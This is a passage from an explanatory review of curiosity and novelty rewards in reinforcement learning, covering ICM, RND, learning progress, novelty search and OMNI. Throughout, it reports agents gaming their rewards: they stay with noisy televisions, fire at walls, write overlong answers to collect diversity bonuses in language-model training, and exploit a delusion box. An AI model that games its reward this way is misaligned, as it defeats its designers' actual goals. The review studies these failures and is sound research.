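| Button, 3 pictures | 11.5 | 10.0 | 6.5 | 3.8 |
| Button, 10 pictures | 10.9 | 10.5 | 8.3 | 4.7 |
| Button, 30 pictures | 8.5 | 6.9 | 6.3 | 4.9 |
| Dots, changing at every step | 11.6 | 7.7 | 8.7 | 6.0 |
| Dots, changing with the button | 9.8 | 7.6 | 6.1 | 5.7 |

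The results for the easier maze are weak evidence against curiosity. The ICM agents lost more than half of their score, but so did the agents with no curiosity reward. A screen that hides a quarter of the view makes the task harder for any agent, and a useless extra button may do the same.

The harder maze is more informative. With the screen added, the agents without curiosity lost little or nothing in two of the five tests and roughly a quarter of their score in the other three, while the ICM agents lost about half of their score or more in every test. The ICM agents had a small lead without the screen, although scores varied widely between runs, and fell behind in all five tests once it was added.

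ICM's score in the harder maze fell from 11.2 to 6.0 when the dots changed at every step, which qualifies its earlier success with white noise. The dots did not depend on the agent's actions, so ICM should have filtered them out. Pathak and colleagues had used a single fixed maze and a different training method, and either difference could explain the discrepancy. In the test with dots, the screen was always in view, so the agent could not seek out the noise or walk away from it. If the noise got into the features, it would have added a similar amount of reward to every action and made it harder to tell which actions led somewhere new.

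### Firing at walls when there was no television

Savinov and colleagues also found an unintended distraction. The standard actions in their mazes included firing a gadget, which was useless for finding the goal. The ICM agents learned to fire it until they ran out of ammunition.

To measure the effect on exploration, the researchers removed the task reward and scored agents by the area they covered. An agent with no reward of any kind, which in effect moved at random, scored 191. The ICM agent, whose reward Pathak and colleagues had introduced to encourage exploration, scored 72. Its coverage rose early in training and then declined as the firing became more persistent.

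Removing the gadget did not solve the problem, as the ICM agent scored 87 and the random agent 217. Based on videos, Savinov and colleagues suspected that the ICM agent was staying close to walls with varied textures, where a small movement changes the whole view and makes the next image hard to predict.

Neither of these distractions needs randomness. Savinov and Lillicrap explain that an agent could in theory predict what a shot does to a wall, but that this seems to take more knowledge of physics than the agent has. The error in the formula above is then reducible in principle, but not by this model. Removing every random object from an environment therefore might not prevent the problem.

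These comparisons come from researchers with a rival method, which did better than ICM in the mazes with sparse or no reward. To make the comparisons fairer, they first checked that their version of ICM matched the published results in the Doom maze, and they used the standard set of actions rather than looking for one that would cause trouble.

A curiosity reward can also run out. Pathak and colleagues trained an agent on the first level of Super Mario Bros. and then moved it to the third, where it covered an average distance of 319 without further training. After more training on that level, with curiosity as the only reward, the average fell to 98. The agent had reached a point it could not get past and had already learned to predict everything before it. With almost no reward left, its behaviour slowly deteriorated.

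These experiments all date from 2017 and 2018 and used small networks by current standards, but the formula is still in use. *Learning to See through Action* (2026) presents a robot-learning system that computes curiosity from the errors of its vision and world models. *Curiosity-Critic* (2026) compares Schmidhuber's original reward with others on a grid where some cells show random values, and again describes the noisy-television failure.

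### Why this is degeneration and not tampering

An agent that keeps switching channels earns the reward that its designers specified. Its predictions are wrong, the formula measures the error correctly, and changing the channel is one of the actions the designers provided. Unlike H59, the agent does not alter the reward calculation.

The designers wanted the agent to learn but rewarded it for surprise, so the agent is arguably exploiting the difference between the two. It can do this even if surprise is computed correctly, because an ideal measurement would reward the coin toss just as much. The agent also doesn't need to recognise the television as an easy source of reward, because training makes actions more likely when they have led to high reward.

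Lenat could stop H59 by locking the code that assigned credit, but locking the code that computes prediction error would leave the agent in front of the television, because that code already computes what its designers specified. The designers have to reward something else, such as learning progress.

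## Repairs to curiosity rewards and the traps that remain

When a curiosity reward is based on prediction error, an agent can earn it from noise as readily as from anything it could learn. Researchers have tried to fix this by changing what the agent predicts, giving it a memory, estimating the noise, and rewarding improvement in prediction instead of error. Most of these repairs work against some sources of noise and fail against others.

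### Random network distillation

The television keeps paying because the current picture gives no clue to the next one. Burda, Edwards and colleagues (2018), in *Exploration by Random Network Distillation*, replaced this prediction problem with one that always has a definite answer. Their method, RND, uses two neural networks. The *target* network keeps its random starting values and turns each observation x into a list of numbers, f(x). The *predictor* network learns to produce the same list from the same observation, using the observations that the agent collects. The reward is the squared difference between the two lists:

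r = ‖f̂(x) − f(x)‖²

The predictor now has to match the target's output for the picture on screen, rather than predict the future. If the screen shows heads or tails at random, the predictor has only two pictures to learn. It soon matches the target on both, so the reward falls to almost nothing even though the next toss is just as uncertain.

RND rewards novelty because its predictor's error is large on observations unlike those it has trained on. To check this, Burda and colleagues trained a predictor on images of handwritten zeros mixed with varying numbers of another digit. The error on new images of the other digit was smaller when the training set had more examples of that digit. The reward would be useless if the predictor learned to copy the target on every possible image, but ordinary training did not generalise that far.

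The main test was the Atari game Montezuma's Revenge, where the player crosses rooms full of traps and rewards can be hundreds of steps apart. The game used *sticky actions*, meaning it sometimes repeated the agent's previous action instead of carrying out the new one. RND agents that also received the game score averaged 8,152 points, compared with 2,497 for agents without a bonus and 4,753 for an average human player.

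A third group received a bonus for errors in predicting the next observation and averaged only 400. These agents ended up moving back and forth between two rooms. The sticky actions had accidentally created a noisy television, because agents close to the boundary could not know whether the game would carry out the next step and take them across.

RND had a different problem. Once an agent had collected all the points it could get reliably, it often kept returning to dangerous objects. It jumped back and forth over a moving skull, moved in between laser gates, and got on and off disappearing bridges. Burda and colleagues suggest that the predictor's error stays high in these situations because they are hard to get into, so the agent rarely experiences them. The reward has degenerated here, since RND cannot distinguish states that are rare because they are dangerous from those that are rare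 because they are far away.

RND also did too little to encourage long plans. The first level has six doors but only four keys, each of which works once. To finish the level, the player must save two keys for the last two doors by leaving two easier doors shut, even though opening those brings an immediate reward. The agents rarely found this strategy.

### Noise that the agent switches on

Many researchers assumed that RND and *ensembles* were immune to noisy televisions. Ensembles train several models on the same data and reward the agent where the models' forecasts disagree. On pure noise, the models should all settle on the same average forecast, so the disagreement should disappear.

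In *How to Stay Curious while avoiding Noisy TVs using Aleatoric Uncertainty Estimation*, Mavor-Parker, Young and colleagues (2022) found that noise triggered by the agent's own actions could trap both RND and ensembles. In a multi-room grid world, they added an action that only replaced about half of the next observation with random values. RND explored well without this noise and poorly with it, while ensembles handled the noise. In Super Mario Bros. and Space Invaders, they added an action that replaced the next frame with a random image from CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs. This trapped RND, ensembles and ICM, the curiosity module that ignores whatever the agent cannot influence.

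The researchers attribute the failures of RND and ensembles to the number of new states in the trap. RND can quickly learn a screen that shows only two pictures, but a screen of just 100 black-and-white pixels has about 10³⁰ (2¹⁰⁰) possible pictures, so almost every button press shows one the predictor has not seen. The reward then falls only if the predictor generalises from old noise to new noise, which may take longer than the whole training run.

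Noise that the agent can trigger is a stronger trap than noise that is always present, because the action that triggers it becomes more rewarding than the others, so training steers the agent towards taking that action.

### A memory of reachable places

Savinov and colleagues proposed an alternative to ICM that compares the current observation with a memory of earlier ones. A neural network learns to judge whether two observations are close together in time, which serves as an estimate of how many steps separate them. According to *A Short Survey On Memory Based Reinforcement Learning* (2019), the agent receives a bonus when this estimate exceeds a threshold, and then adds the new observation to the memory.

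Under this rule, an agent earns nothing for small changes. Firing at a wall changes the view, but the new view is only one action away from one in memory. Savinov and Lillicrap report that their agent explored the maze in the same conditions where the ICM agent had kept firing at walls. An agent that runs in circles stops earning the bonus after the first lap.

The memory also handles a television with a limited number of channels, because after enough presses every show is in memory and the random order no longer matters. But if the screen never repeats a picture, the bonus stops only when the network rates each new picture as close to an old one.

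A later method called EDT also rewards estimated distance in time from remembered observations. *Beyond Noisy-TVs* reports a test in which an image of a 0 always led to the same 0, while an image of a 1 led to a random digit from 2 to 9. EDT kept giving the random transitions a higher reward. This result does not show how the original method would have done, but both methods use the same basic rule.

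### Subtracting the expected noise

Mavor-Parker and colleagues tried to estimate σ², the part of the expected squared error that comes from noise, and subtract it. Their network makes two predictions: the average next observation, μ̂, and how much the observation will vary around that average, v̂. The reward is

r = ‖o′ − μ̂‖² − w × v̂

where o′ is the actual next observation and w sets how much of the estimated noise to subtract.

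The training data doesn't label how noisy each event is, so the network has to learn this from its own errors. For each pixel, training minimises e²/v + c × log v, where e is the error, v is the predicted variance and c is a constant. Predicting a high variance, which amounts to treating the event as unpredictable, reduces the first term but increases the second. Setting the derivative with respect to v to zero gives the best value, v = E/c, where E is the average squared error.

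This shows how the repair can fail. Once the model has learned all it can about a noisy event, E equals σ², and the average reward that remains is σ² × (1 − w/c). If w and c are equal, nothing remains. If w is 1 and c is 10, the agent still receives 90% of the reward for noise. If c is 0.1, the reward becomes negative, which helps explain why the researchers raised negative rewards to zero in the grid world. There they counted how many new states the agent found under different settings:

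| w | c | New states, no television | New states, with television |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.1 | 100 | 70 |
| 1 | 0.1 | 100 | 92 |
| 2 | 0.1 | 115 | 107 |
| 1 | 1 | 85 | 5 |
| 1 | 10 | 44 | 3 |

The fourth row should have worked, according to the formula. Mavor-Parker and colleagues found that the sparse observations in this world made the network less likely to predict uncertainty, so they had to lower c. In Super Mario Bros., the agent that got furthest without the television, a distance of 1,092, used a c of 10. With the television, the same setting gave the shortest distance of the five tried, 451. A designer who tuned c in an environment without noise could therefore choose the setting most vulnerable to it.

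With suitable settings, the agent explored the grid world almost as well with the television as without it, and it beat the other methods in both games when the television was present. Without the television, RND and ICM did better in those games.

The researchers also found a trap that occurs naturally in the Atari game Bank Heist, where the player drives through mazes, robs banks and drops dynamite. The banks move to random places whenever the car leaves a maze and comes back, and the player cannot predict when the dynamite will explode. An agent rewarded only by ICM kept leaving and re-entering mazes and dropping dynamite. Subtracting the estimated noise from ICM's reward freed the agent from this trap.

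Mavor-Parker and colleagues acknowledge that their method is not guaranteed to separate noise cleanly from ignorance. Its variance estimates may also be unreliable for observations unlike the training data, which are the ones a curious agent should seek.

### Explaining the outcome afterwards

*Curiosity in Hindsight* (Jarrett, Tallec and colleagues, 2022) proposes a reward for outcomes that the agent cannot explain even afterwards. The paper gives the example of someone who bets on a six and loses. They could not have predicted the result, but they can explain it once they know that the die showed a three, so the loss gives them no reason to think that they misunderstand the game.

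Their method works in three steps:

1. A *generator* network sees the state, the action and the actual outcome, and produces a summary Z of what was unpredictable, such as the number on the die.
2. A *reconstructor* network receives the state, the action and Z, and tries to work out the outcome.
3. The agent's reward is the reconstruction error plus a term that measures how much Z depends on the state and action.

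Without the second term, Z could copy the outcome, so every reconstruction would be perfect and the agent would have no reason to explore. The second term pushes Z to contain only what the state and action do not determine. If the agent does not yet know the rules of the game, it cannot work out who won from the number on the die alone, so some error remains and the agent has a reason to keep playing.

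Jarrett and colleagues added this reward to BYOL-Explore, an agent that earns rewards for errors in predicting features of future observations. In a small maze, they overlaid the view with random pixels whenever the agent chose to do nothing. The original agent kept choosing to do nothing, and RND also explored much less. The agent with hindsight explored as well as it had without the noise. In Montezuma's Revenge with sticky actions and no reward from the game score, the original agent made almost no progress, while the agent with hindsight found most of the rooms.

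The new agent could find rooms without playing well. With sticky actions, it found about 25% fewer rooms than in the ordinary game, but its score fell by about 75%. The researchers explain that sticky actions also make the game harder, so the agent spent most of its time in the earlier rooms.

The mathematical guarantee that the reward reaches zero assumes that the networks can represent the world exactly and that training finds the best solution. In practice, the reconstruction error became very small but did not vanish, which leaves a little reward for noise. Some predictable information also leaked into Z, which reduces the reward for things the agent could still learn. Even a small leak can matter in Montezuma's Revenge, where the room number alone determines much of what appears on the screen. Most comparisons used three training runs, and the one across ten Atari games used a single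 run per game.

### Learning Progress Monitoring

Schmidhuber's 1991 remedy was to reward improvement in the model's predictions. Burda and colleagues thought such methods required too much computation to use at scale. Zhibo Hou, Zhiyu An and Wan Du returned to the idea in *Beyond Noisy-TVs* with Learning Progress Monitoring (LPM).

They define the problem by splitting the next observation into two parts:

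o′ = g(s′, a) + ε

The first part, g(s′, a), depends on the next state s′ and the action a. The second part, ε, is noise unrelated to how the environment works. As ε grows, it dominates what the agent observes, and rewards for error or novelty increasingly follow the noise. This definition covers a television whether it is always on or the agent switches it on. It does not cover randomness in the environment's own events, such as the moving banks. A reward for improvement should give nothing for those either once the agent has learned their average behaviour.

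The obvious way to measure improvement is to keep an old copy of the model and compare its error with the new one's. LPM instead trains a second network, the *error model*, to predict how large the old model's error would have been:

1. A *dynamics model* predicts the next observation from the current observation and action. LPM records the logarithm of its average squared error.
2. The transition goes into one store, and the error goes into a separate queue that keeps only the most recent entries.
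3. The reward is the error model's forecast of the previous dynamics model's log error, minus the current dynamics model's actual log error. Until the queue is full, the reward is zero.
4. The agent updates its policy using this reward and any task reward.
5. After every N steps, both networks train on the stored data, and the cycle continues.

If the squared error at some place falls from 0.4 to 0.2, the reward is ln 0.4 − ln 0.2, or about 0.69. At a noisy screen, the error model learns the usual size of the error, and the current model's error is no smaller on average. The rewards there therefore average about zero, although individual rewards may be positive or negative.

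Hou, An and Du prove that this reward is at least a constant times the information gained about the model's parameters. This lower limit allows a large reward for a small gain, so it does not show that the reward is a "monotone indicator" of information gain, as they describe it. The proof also assumes independent, normally distributed noise and uses an average over the model's prior beliefs that the error model can only approximate.

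In the test with handwritten digits, LPM's reward for both predictable and random transitions reached zero after about 150 training steps. The noise-subtracting method took about 400 steps and gave random transitions more reward in the meantime. A later test used a three-room maze with 2,176 places to visit, with results averaged over ten runs. LPM reached the most places when the maze had a wall of flickering pixels (1,434) and when an idle action displayed random photographs (1,340). Without noise, EDT came first with 1,276, slightly ahead of LPM.

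A test with continuous controls shows the same trade-off more clearly. The agent drove a car in a hilly landscape, and the researchers divided its possible positions and speeds into 100 cells. In the noisy version, an extra control froze the car and replaced the observation with random numbers.

| Method | What it rewards | Cells visited, no noise | Cells visited, with noise |
|---|---|---|---|
| LPM | Improvement in prediction | 76.5% | 67.0% |
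| Ensemble | Disagreement between models | 91.2% | 61.0% |
| EDT | Distance in time from memory | 82.2% | 53.5% |
| EME | Scaled distance between successive states | 89.2% | 32.5% |
| RND | Error in copying a random network | 45.5% | 28.0% |
| Noise subtraction | Error minus estimated noise | 33.0% | 13.2% |
| ICM | Error in predicting features | 90.9% | 12.8% |

Adding noise reduced LPM's exploration the least, but four of the other six methods explored more than LPM when there was no noise. LPM's lead over the ensemble in the noisy version is also uncertain, since the average comes from five runs and LPM's results had a standard deviation of 14.6 percentage points.

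In Atari games that also gave a task reward, LPM scored highest in four of six comparisons, and noise reduced its score by less than 5% in each game. It began scoring in Montezuma's Revenge within 20 million steps, while RND needed at least 40 million. In a grid world with deadly lava, it did about as well as ICM.

### Trivia, forgetting and ever smaller gains

A reward for learning progress defends well against noise, but an agent could still earn it by memorising learnable trivia, such as the telephone directory. A large enough environment could keep supplying such facts.

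Forgetting might give an agent an endless supply of reward for learning progress, even in a small world. Suppose an agent studies room A until its prediction error falls from 1 to 0.2, and earns 0.8 for the improvement. It then studies room B, and the new training raises its error in A back to 1. If the agent is rewarded only for progress in the room it is in, it loses nothing for forgetting A, so it can return, earn another 0.8, and repeat the cycle. Training on stored transitions from both rooms, as LPM does, should make this harder but does not rule it out.

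LPM's logarithm could also let a model keep collecting reward for refining one unimportant prediction long after the gains stopped mattering. If the reward is the plain fall in error, an agent's total reward from a place cannot exceed its starting error there, unless it forgets. Under LPM, each halving of the error adds 0.69, whether the error falls from 0.4 to 0.2 or from 0.0004 to 0.0002. In practice, limits on the network's accuracy would eventually stop the improvement.

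These problems follow from the formulas, and *Beyond Noisy-TVs* does not test for any of them. Its environments contained unlearnable noise but no large supply of learnable trivia, and it did not measure whether agents returned to places that their models had forgotten. The agents covered the mazes well, which suggests that neither problem was severe there. Learnable trivia is a practical concern when choosing training tasks, which is why OMNI combines learning progress with a language model's judgment of what is interesting.

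### Knowledge-seeking agents and the delusion box

A more basic problem arises if an agent can control its own observations. In 2011, Mark Ring and Laurent Orseau imagined a *delusion box*, a device between the agent and the world that lets the agent change what it observes. Unlike H59, which changed the record behind its score, an agent that maximises the reward it observes could set the box to show the highest possible reward at every step.

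Ring and Orseau argued that an agent seeking knowledge would have no reason to stay in a box that lets it program its own observations, because it would learn nothing new about the outside world from them. How well this works depends on how the designer defines knowledge. An agent that simply prefers observations it considered unlikely avoids the box but can still get stuck at a source of random noise.

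Orseau, Tor Lattimore and Marcus Hutter addressed this in 2013 with a knowledge-seeking agent for environments that contain randomness. The agent chooses actions by how much information it expects to gain from them, and they showed that it does not treat noise as information.

Suppose an agent thinks a coin is equally likely to be fair or to have two heads. Before the first toss, its expected information gain is about 0.31 bits, because tails would settle the question and heads would make two heads more likely. Once it sees tails, it knows the coin is fair, so the expected information gain from every later toss is zero, whereas a reward for surprise would stay positive.

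This ideal agent also cannot earn extra reward by forgetting. It updates its beliefs without losing earlier evidence, so its total expected gain cannot exceed the uncertainty it started with. But it would still learn trivia. In its most general form, it considers every environment that a computer could simulate, and no program can compute this exactly. The ideal agent therefore serves as a standard for judging practical rewards, which have to rely on approximate models.

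### Capped bonuses for language models

Researchers also use curiosity bonuses when training language models to solve mathematics problems. The model writes several answers to each problem, and a program rewards those whose final result matches the known solution. This reward alone can make the model settle too early on a narrow range of approaches. Two research groups added a bonus for unusual answers, and both expected the model to exploit it.

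Dai, Song and colleagues (2025), in *CDE*, base their bonus on *perplexity*, a measure of how unlikely the model itself considered the words it wrote. Their bonus B is the average of −log p over the words, or parts of words, in the answer, where p is the probability that the model gave to each one. A model could raise B by writing nonsense, so they limit the bonus to a fraction of the correctness reward r:

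total = r + ω × min(|r|/κ, α × B)

Here α scales the bonus, κ sets the limit, and the weight ω usually shrinks during training. For example, if κ is 4 and ω is 1, a correct answer worth 1 can rise to at most 1.25, and a wrong answer worth −1 can rise to at most −0.75, however strange it is. If wrong answers are worth 0, they receive no bonus.

The bonus raised average accuracy on four sets of mathematics problems from 48.2% to 50.6%. When Dai and colleagues kept ω constant throughout training, accuracy was 48.2%, the same as without the bonus, so the benefit depended on withdrawing the bonus. They do not report results without the cap, so its contribution is unknown.

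*Diversity-Incentivized Exploration for Versatile Reasoning* (Hu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) reports that kind of test for a related method, DIVER. For each problem, the model writes eight answers, and DIVER rewards each answer for differing from the other seven. One version of the reward measures differences in wording, and the other measures the share of an answer's formulas that appear in none of the other seven.

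Hu and colleagues calculate this bonus from the change in diversity as the answer grows, a technique they prove leaves the best policy unchanged. But the changes add up to the diversity of the finished answer, so two correct answers that the checker treats alike can receive different total rewards. This is intended, but it also gives the model something to exploit. The researchers therefore also cap the bonus, reduce its weight over time, and give it only for correct answers.

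Their ablation, an experiment that changes one part of a method to see what it contributes, tested the last safeguard, which was to give the bonus only for correct answers. When they gave it for all answers, or only for wrong ones, the answers became extremely long, because longer answers earned more diversity reward, and test accuracy fell sharply. A length penalty stopped the growth, but accuracy remained poor. Giving the bonus only for correct answers avoided both problems. With this rule, the version that combined both diversity measures averaged 43.1% on the main mathematics tests, compared with 40.7% for a standard training method.

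The length penalty removed one visible way of gaming the bonus but did not make diversity a better guide to correctness. The rule that worked relied on the answer key. New research ideas have no answer key, so the designers of a system that proposes them cannot simply restrict a novelty bonus to the correct ones.

Novelty may be a reason to distrust a high score. Yu, Wu and Block (2026), in *From Curiosity to Caution*, turned RND's error into a penalty. They had a language model write up to 512 answers to each of a set of school mathematics questions, and used a reward model, a network trained to score answers, to select the best. As the number of answers grew, the accuracy of the selected ones rose to 79.3%, then fell to 71.5%, because the larger pool contained more unusual answers that the reward model overrated. Subtracting a penalty for unfamiliar answers from the reward model's score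 raised the peak to 82.6% and kept accuracy at 81.1% with all 512. The penalty worked best when the predictor learned to copy the reward model's internal features. With a random target network, as in the original RND, accuracy with 512 answers never exceeded 74.9%.

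## Novelty search and OMNI: choosing which differences count

DIVER's bonus for unusual answers helped only when an answer key determined which answers could earn it. Novelty search, an older method, has no such check and rewards a program only for behaving differently from earlier ones. Yet in some mazes it reaches the goal far more often than a search that rewards getting close to the goal. Its success depends on which differences the designer counts. OMNI, a later method, leaves much of that choice to a language model.

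### Searching without a goal

Novelty search is an *evolutionary algorithm*, which keeps a population of candidate programs, scores each one, and makes altered copies of those with the highest scores. The score, called *fitness*, usually measures closeness to a goal. A score like that can mislead the search when the route to the goal first leads away from it. In *Abandoning Objectives*, Lehman and Stanley (2011) call such problems *deceptive* and compare them to a Chinese finger trap, in which you have to push your fingers together before you can pull them out.

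Lehman and Stanley (2008), in *Exploiting Open-Endedness to Solve Problems Through the Search for Novelty*, proposed rewarding novelty instead of fitness. A new behaviour may be a stepping stone to something useful, even if nobody can predict what. For example, a reward for distance may teach a two-legged robot to fall as far forward as it can, which doesn't lead to walking. Novelty search rewards each new way of falling. Once the robot has tried the easy ones, it has to stay upright for a while to do anything new.

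The method works as follows:

1. The designer chooses a *behaviour description*, a list of numbers that sums up what a candidate did. For a robot in a maze, this could be the position where it stopped.
2. The algorithm compares each new description x with those of the current population and an archive of earlier behaviours. The novelty score is the average distance to the k nearest ones.
3. If the score exceeds a threshold, the description enters the archive permanently. This discourages the search from returning to places it has already explored.
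4. The candidates with the highest scores become the parents of new ones.

Suppose three earlier robots stopped at A (0, 0), B (3, 0) and C (0, 4). The goal is at (0, 2), behind a wall, and k is 2. Two new robots, P and Q, then stop at different places.

| New robot | Distance to A | Distance to B | Distance to C | Novelty score | Distance to goal |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| P, at (0, 1) | 1 | 3.2 | 3 | 2 | 1 |
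| Q, at (3, 4) | 5 | 4 | 3 | 3.5 | 3.6 |

A goal-directed search would favour P, while novelty search favours Q. Once Q is in the archive, another robot that stops at the same place scores only 1.5, the average of 0 and 3.

### The maze with and without its outer walls

Lehman and Stanley tested this on simulated robots, each controlled by a small neural network. A robot could sense nearby walls and the direction of the goal, and had a limited time to reach it. The goal-directed search scored a robot by how close it finished to the goal, and novelty search scored it by how far it finished from where other robots had. Both used NEAT, an evolutionary algorithm that starts with small networks and gradually adds connections. As a control, they also ran NEAT with parents chosen at random.

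The mazes contained dead ends close to the goal. In the harder maze, a robot had to pass through areas much further from the goal before reaching it. Lehman and Stanley later removed two walls from this maze so robots could wander into unlimited empty space.

| Maze | Runs solved by novelty search | Runs solved by goal-directed search | Runs solved with random parents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Medium, enclosed | 40 of 40 | 40 of 40 | 21 of 40 |
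| Hard, enclosed | 39 of 40 | 3 of 40 | 4 of 40 |
| Hard, unenclosed | 5 of 100 | 2 of 100 | Not reported |

Novelty search was also faster in the medium maze, where it tested about 18,000 robots on average before finding a solution, compared with 56,000 for the goal-directed search. In the hard enclosed maze, rewarding closeness to the goal was no better than choosing parents at random.

Opening the maze cut novelty search's success rate from 98% to 5%. In the enclosed maze, a robot could reach new places only by getting better at steering around walls. In the open one, it could stop at a new spot outside by wandering off in a slightly different direction. This is degeneration, since the positions are new and the distances are correct, but the robots learn nothing useful about the maze. Goal-directed search did no better in the open maze, with 2 successes to novelty search's 5, a difference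 that is not statistically significant.

### The value judgment inside the distance

Lehman and Stanley write that the measure of novelty "must be fitted to the domain". They described a robot by its final position, so different routes to the same place counted as identical. Novelty search never used the location of the goal, but its designers chose this measure because they knew the task was to reach a place.

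Novelty search measured behaviour differently for a simulated two-legged robot. Because the rhythm of a walk matters, it recorded the robot's position every second for up to 15 seconds. Over 50 runs, it produced robots that walked 4.04 metres on average, compared with 2.88 metres for a search that rewarded distance.

The description doesn't have to be exact. In the hard enclosed maze, Lehman and Stanley recorded up to 200 positions along each robot's route, and novelty search did about as well as before. They also divided the maze into a grid and treated all positions within a square as identical. With only 16 squares, the search took about three times as long but still found solutions.

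Describing each robot only by its distance from the goal reduced the success rate much more, to 11 of 40 runs. In the three-point example, Q and B are on opposite sides of the maze but equally far from the goal, so this description doesn't distinguish them. Q's novelty score falls to 0.8, while P scores 1, so the search now favours P. Lehman and Stanley conclude that merging behaviours is harmful when it hides the stepping stones to a solution. They also advise merging differences that are irrelevant to the objective, which requires the designer to know what is relevant.

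In the open maze, a designer could treat every position outside as the same place. Wandering off would then soon stop being rewarded, but only because the designer had decided that the outside didn't matter. Lehman and Stanley suggest a more general version, in which a candidate has to meet some minimal criterion before its novelty counts.

They expect novelty search to work best when rewarding closeness to the goal misleads the search, the designer has an intuitive way to describe behaviour, and the environment limits what a candidate can do. Walls limit a robot in a maze, and physics limits a walking robot. Classifying patterns has no comparable limits, so they doubt that novelty search would suit it without artificial limits. They also think NEAT helps by trying simple networks before complicated ones, which delays chaotic behaviours that are new but useless.

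Novelty search does not try to improve a solution once it has found one. It can keep evolving networks indefinitely, each stopping at a slightly different point in the maze. Lehman and Stanley acknowledge that people would find most of these results underwhelming, and leave the difference between complex behaviour and interesting behaviour for future work.

### OMNI's two filters

In *OMNI*, Zhang, Lehman, Stanley and colleagues (2023) took up this problem for agents that have a very long or endless list of tasks they could practise. Learning progress can steer an agent away from tasks that are too hard or already mastered, but not from learnable trivia. In their example, an agent keeps learning to arrange silverware in slightly new ways.

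OMNI's first filter measures learning progress by changes in the agent's success rate. It adjusts the rate for what random actions would achieve, then keeps a fast-moving average, p_recent, and a slower one, p_gradual. The score is

|f(p_recent) − f(p_gradual)|, where f(p) = 0.9p / (p + 0.1 × (1 − 2p))

The function f gives more weight to improvement on tasks that the agent usually fails. A difference between 0.1 and 0.2 scores 0.19, while one between 0.8 and 0.9 scores only 0.015. A task also scores highly if the agent is getting worse at it, so OMNI returns to skills that the agent is forgetting. The agent isn't rewarded for forgetting, because its own reward still comes from completing tasks.

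The second filter uses a language model to label tasks as interesting or boring:

1. OMNI puts the task with the highest success rate into the interesting group.
2. The language model receives the tasks in this group as skills the agent already has, and identifies which of the remaining tasks are boring.
3. OMNI adds the unlabelled task with the next highest success rate to the interesting group and asks again, until every task has a label.
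4. It multiplies the learning-progress weight of each boring task by 0.001.

Suppose that 15 interesting tasks and 90 boring ones have the same learning-progress weight. The agent would spend 86% of its practice on boring tasks without the second filter, and 0.6% with the filter and correct labels.

### What OMNI learned

Zhang and colleagues tested OMNI in three environments. Crafter is a simplified, two-dimensional version of Minecraft. The researchers added 90 repetitions of its 15 tasks, such as collecting five pieces of wood instead of one, and 1,023 tasks that the agent always failed. BabyAI is a grid world with 1,364 combinations of instructions such as picking up an object and opening a door. AI2-THOR is a simulated kitchen with no fixed list of tasks, where GPT-4 proposed new ones and wrote code to check whether the agent had completed them.

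The table gives the median number of tasks learned in ten runs. A task counted as learned at a success rate of 20% in Crafter and BabyAI, and 60% in AI2-THOR.

| Environment | Tasks chosen at random | Learning progress alone | OMNI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Crafter, all tasks | 4 | 55 | 82 |
| Crafter, the 15 original tasks | 3 | 9 | 14 |
| BabyAI | 1 | 4 | 8 |
| AI2-THOR | 0 | 2 | 13 |

OMNI also learned more of the repetitions in Crafter, even though it rarely practised them. An agent that can reliably collect one piece of wood probably needs little extra training to collect five.

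These results show that filtering out repetitive tasks helps, but they are weaker evidence that the language model can judge which tasks are interesting. The Crafter prompt contained three worked examples, all of which labelled repetitions of a known task as boring, so the researchers had shown the model how to recognise the distractions they had added. In a further test, they added 105 combined tasks, such as collecting wood and making a stone pickaxe, which the examples did not cover. OMNI learned 11 of the 15 original tasks, compared with 9 for learning progress alone, so the model's labels still helped, but by a smaller margin.

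The kitchen prompt had no worked examples, but the comparison there has a different weakness. GPT-4 proposed tasks meant to be both interesting and learnable, while the other two methods received random tasks that could require up to ten steps in a row, so much of OMNI's lead may have come from easier tasks.

Zhang and colleagues also compared the model's labels with an "oracle", their own list of interesting tasks. In the main Crafter and BabyAI experiments, agents did about equally well with either one. This shows that the model could reproduce the researchers' choices, which other people might not share. *A Matter of Interest* (2025) compared people's ratings of mathematics problems with those of language models. The models captured some aspects of human judgment but generally not how much people differ.

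OMNI's language model misjudged some tasks when the researchers added synonyms, such as "gather wood" for "collect wood". It classed the new tasks as boring, but the agent had no knowledge of English and had to learn each phrase separately. OMNI learned 307 tasks in this test, about as many as learning progress alone (302) and far fewer than with the researchers' own list (389). When the researchers told the language model that the agent did not understand synonyms, the total rose to 393. They could detect the mistake because they had a list to compare the model's judgments with, but they acknowledge that making such a list will not always be feasible in more complex environments.

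### From a list of tasks to generated worlds

OMNI could choose or propose tasks only within an existing environment. *OMNI-EPIC* (Faldor, Cully and colleagues, 2024) used language models to write the environments too. For each new task, a model writes code for the simulated world, the reward, and a test of success. An archive stores the tasks that agents have learned and those they have failed.

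The method judges interestingness twice. First, a language model receives a small group of similar tasks from the archive and proposes a new one. After another model writes the code, a second check compares the result with its closest matches in the archive and discards it if it is not interestingly different. This resembles novelty search, except that a language model, rather than a distance, decides whether a difference is large enough. Distance still affects the outcome, because a numerical comparison of the texts selects the earlier tasks that the model receives.

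In a run of 200 iterations, the tasks spread from crossing bridges to kicking balls, delivering objects and operating levers. Faldor and colleagues trained no agents in this run and assumed every task was solvable. They also ran five shorter tests with training. In the one they describe in detail, agents learned 16 tasks and failed 6, and the judge rejected one as uninteresting.

The long run also shows how hard it is to define a trivial variation. One group of tasks involved fetching an object and bringing it back, with variations in setting, number of objects or time limit (three minutes instead of five). Faldor and colleagues consider these variations useful because they may produce more adaptable agents. But in the Crafter experiments, Zhang and colleagues had classified changes in number as boring.

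Removing either the archive or the judgments of interestingness reduced the variety of tasks, measured by how widely their descriptions and code spread across a map of text similarity. The full method also scored higher on a count of tasks that were new, solved and interesting. But a language model decided which tasks were interesting for this count, so the score partly rewards OMNI-EPIC for agreeing with the kind of judge it already uses. The check on whether agents had solved a task agreed with human evaluators only 72.7% of the time.

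Faldor and colleagues report that the count kept rising for as long as their resources allowed them to run the system, and suggest that longer runs could generate tasks endlessly. *Multi-LLM Systems Exhibit Robust Semantic Collapse* (2026) gives some reason for doubt, though it studied a different setting. In its 15 long, open-ended simulations of interacting language models, the range of meanings narrowed rapidly while the wording kept changing. Human discussions on Reddit, matched for topic and length, were more varied. OMNI-EPIC's archive and second check might prevent this narrowing, but its published runs are too short to tell.

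### What happens when the judge becomes the target

Zhang and colleagues use Goodhart's law to argue against formulas for interestingness. An agent rewarded by a formula for novelty may produce many trivial results that differ only superficially. The researchers therefore turn to language models, which have learned from large amounts of people's writing about what they find interesting or boring.

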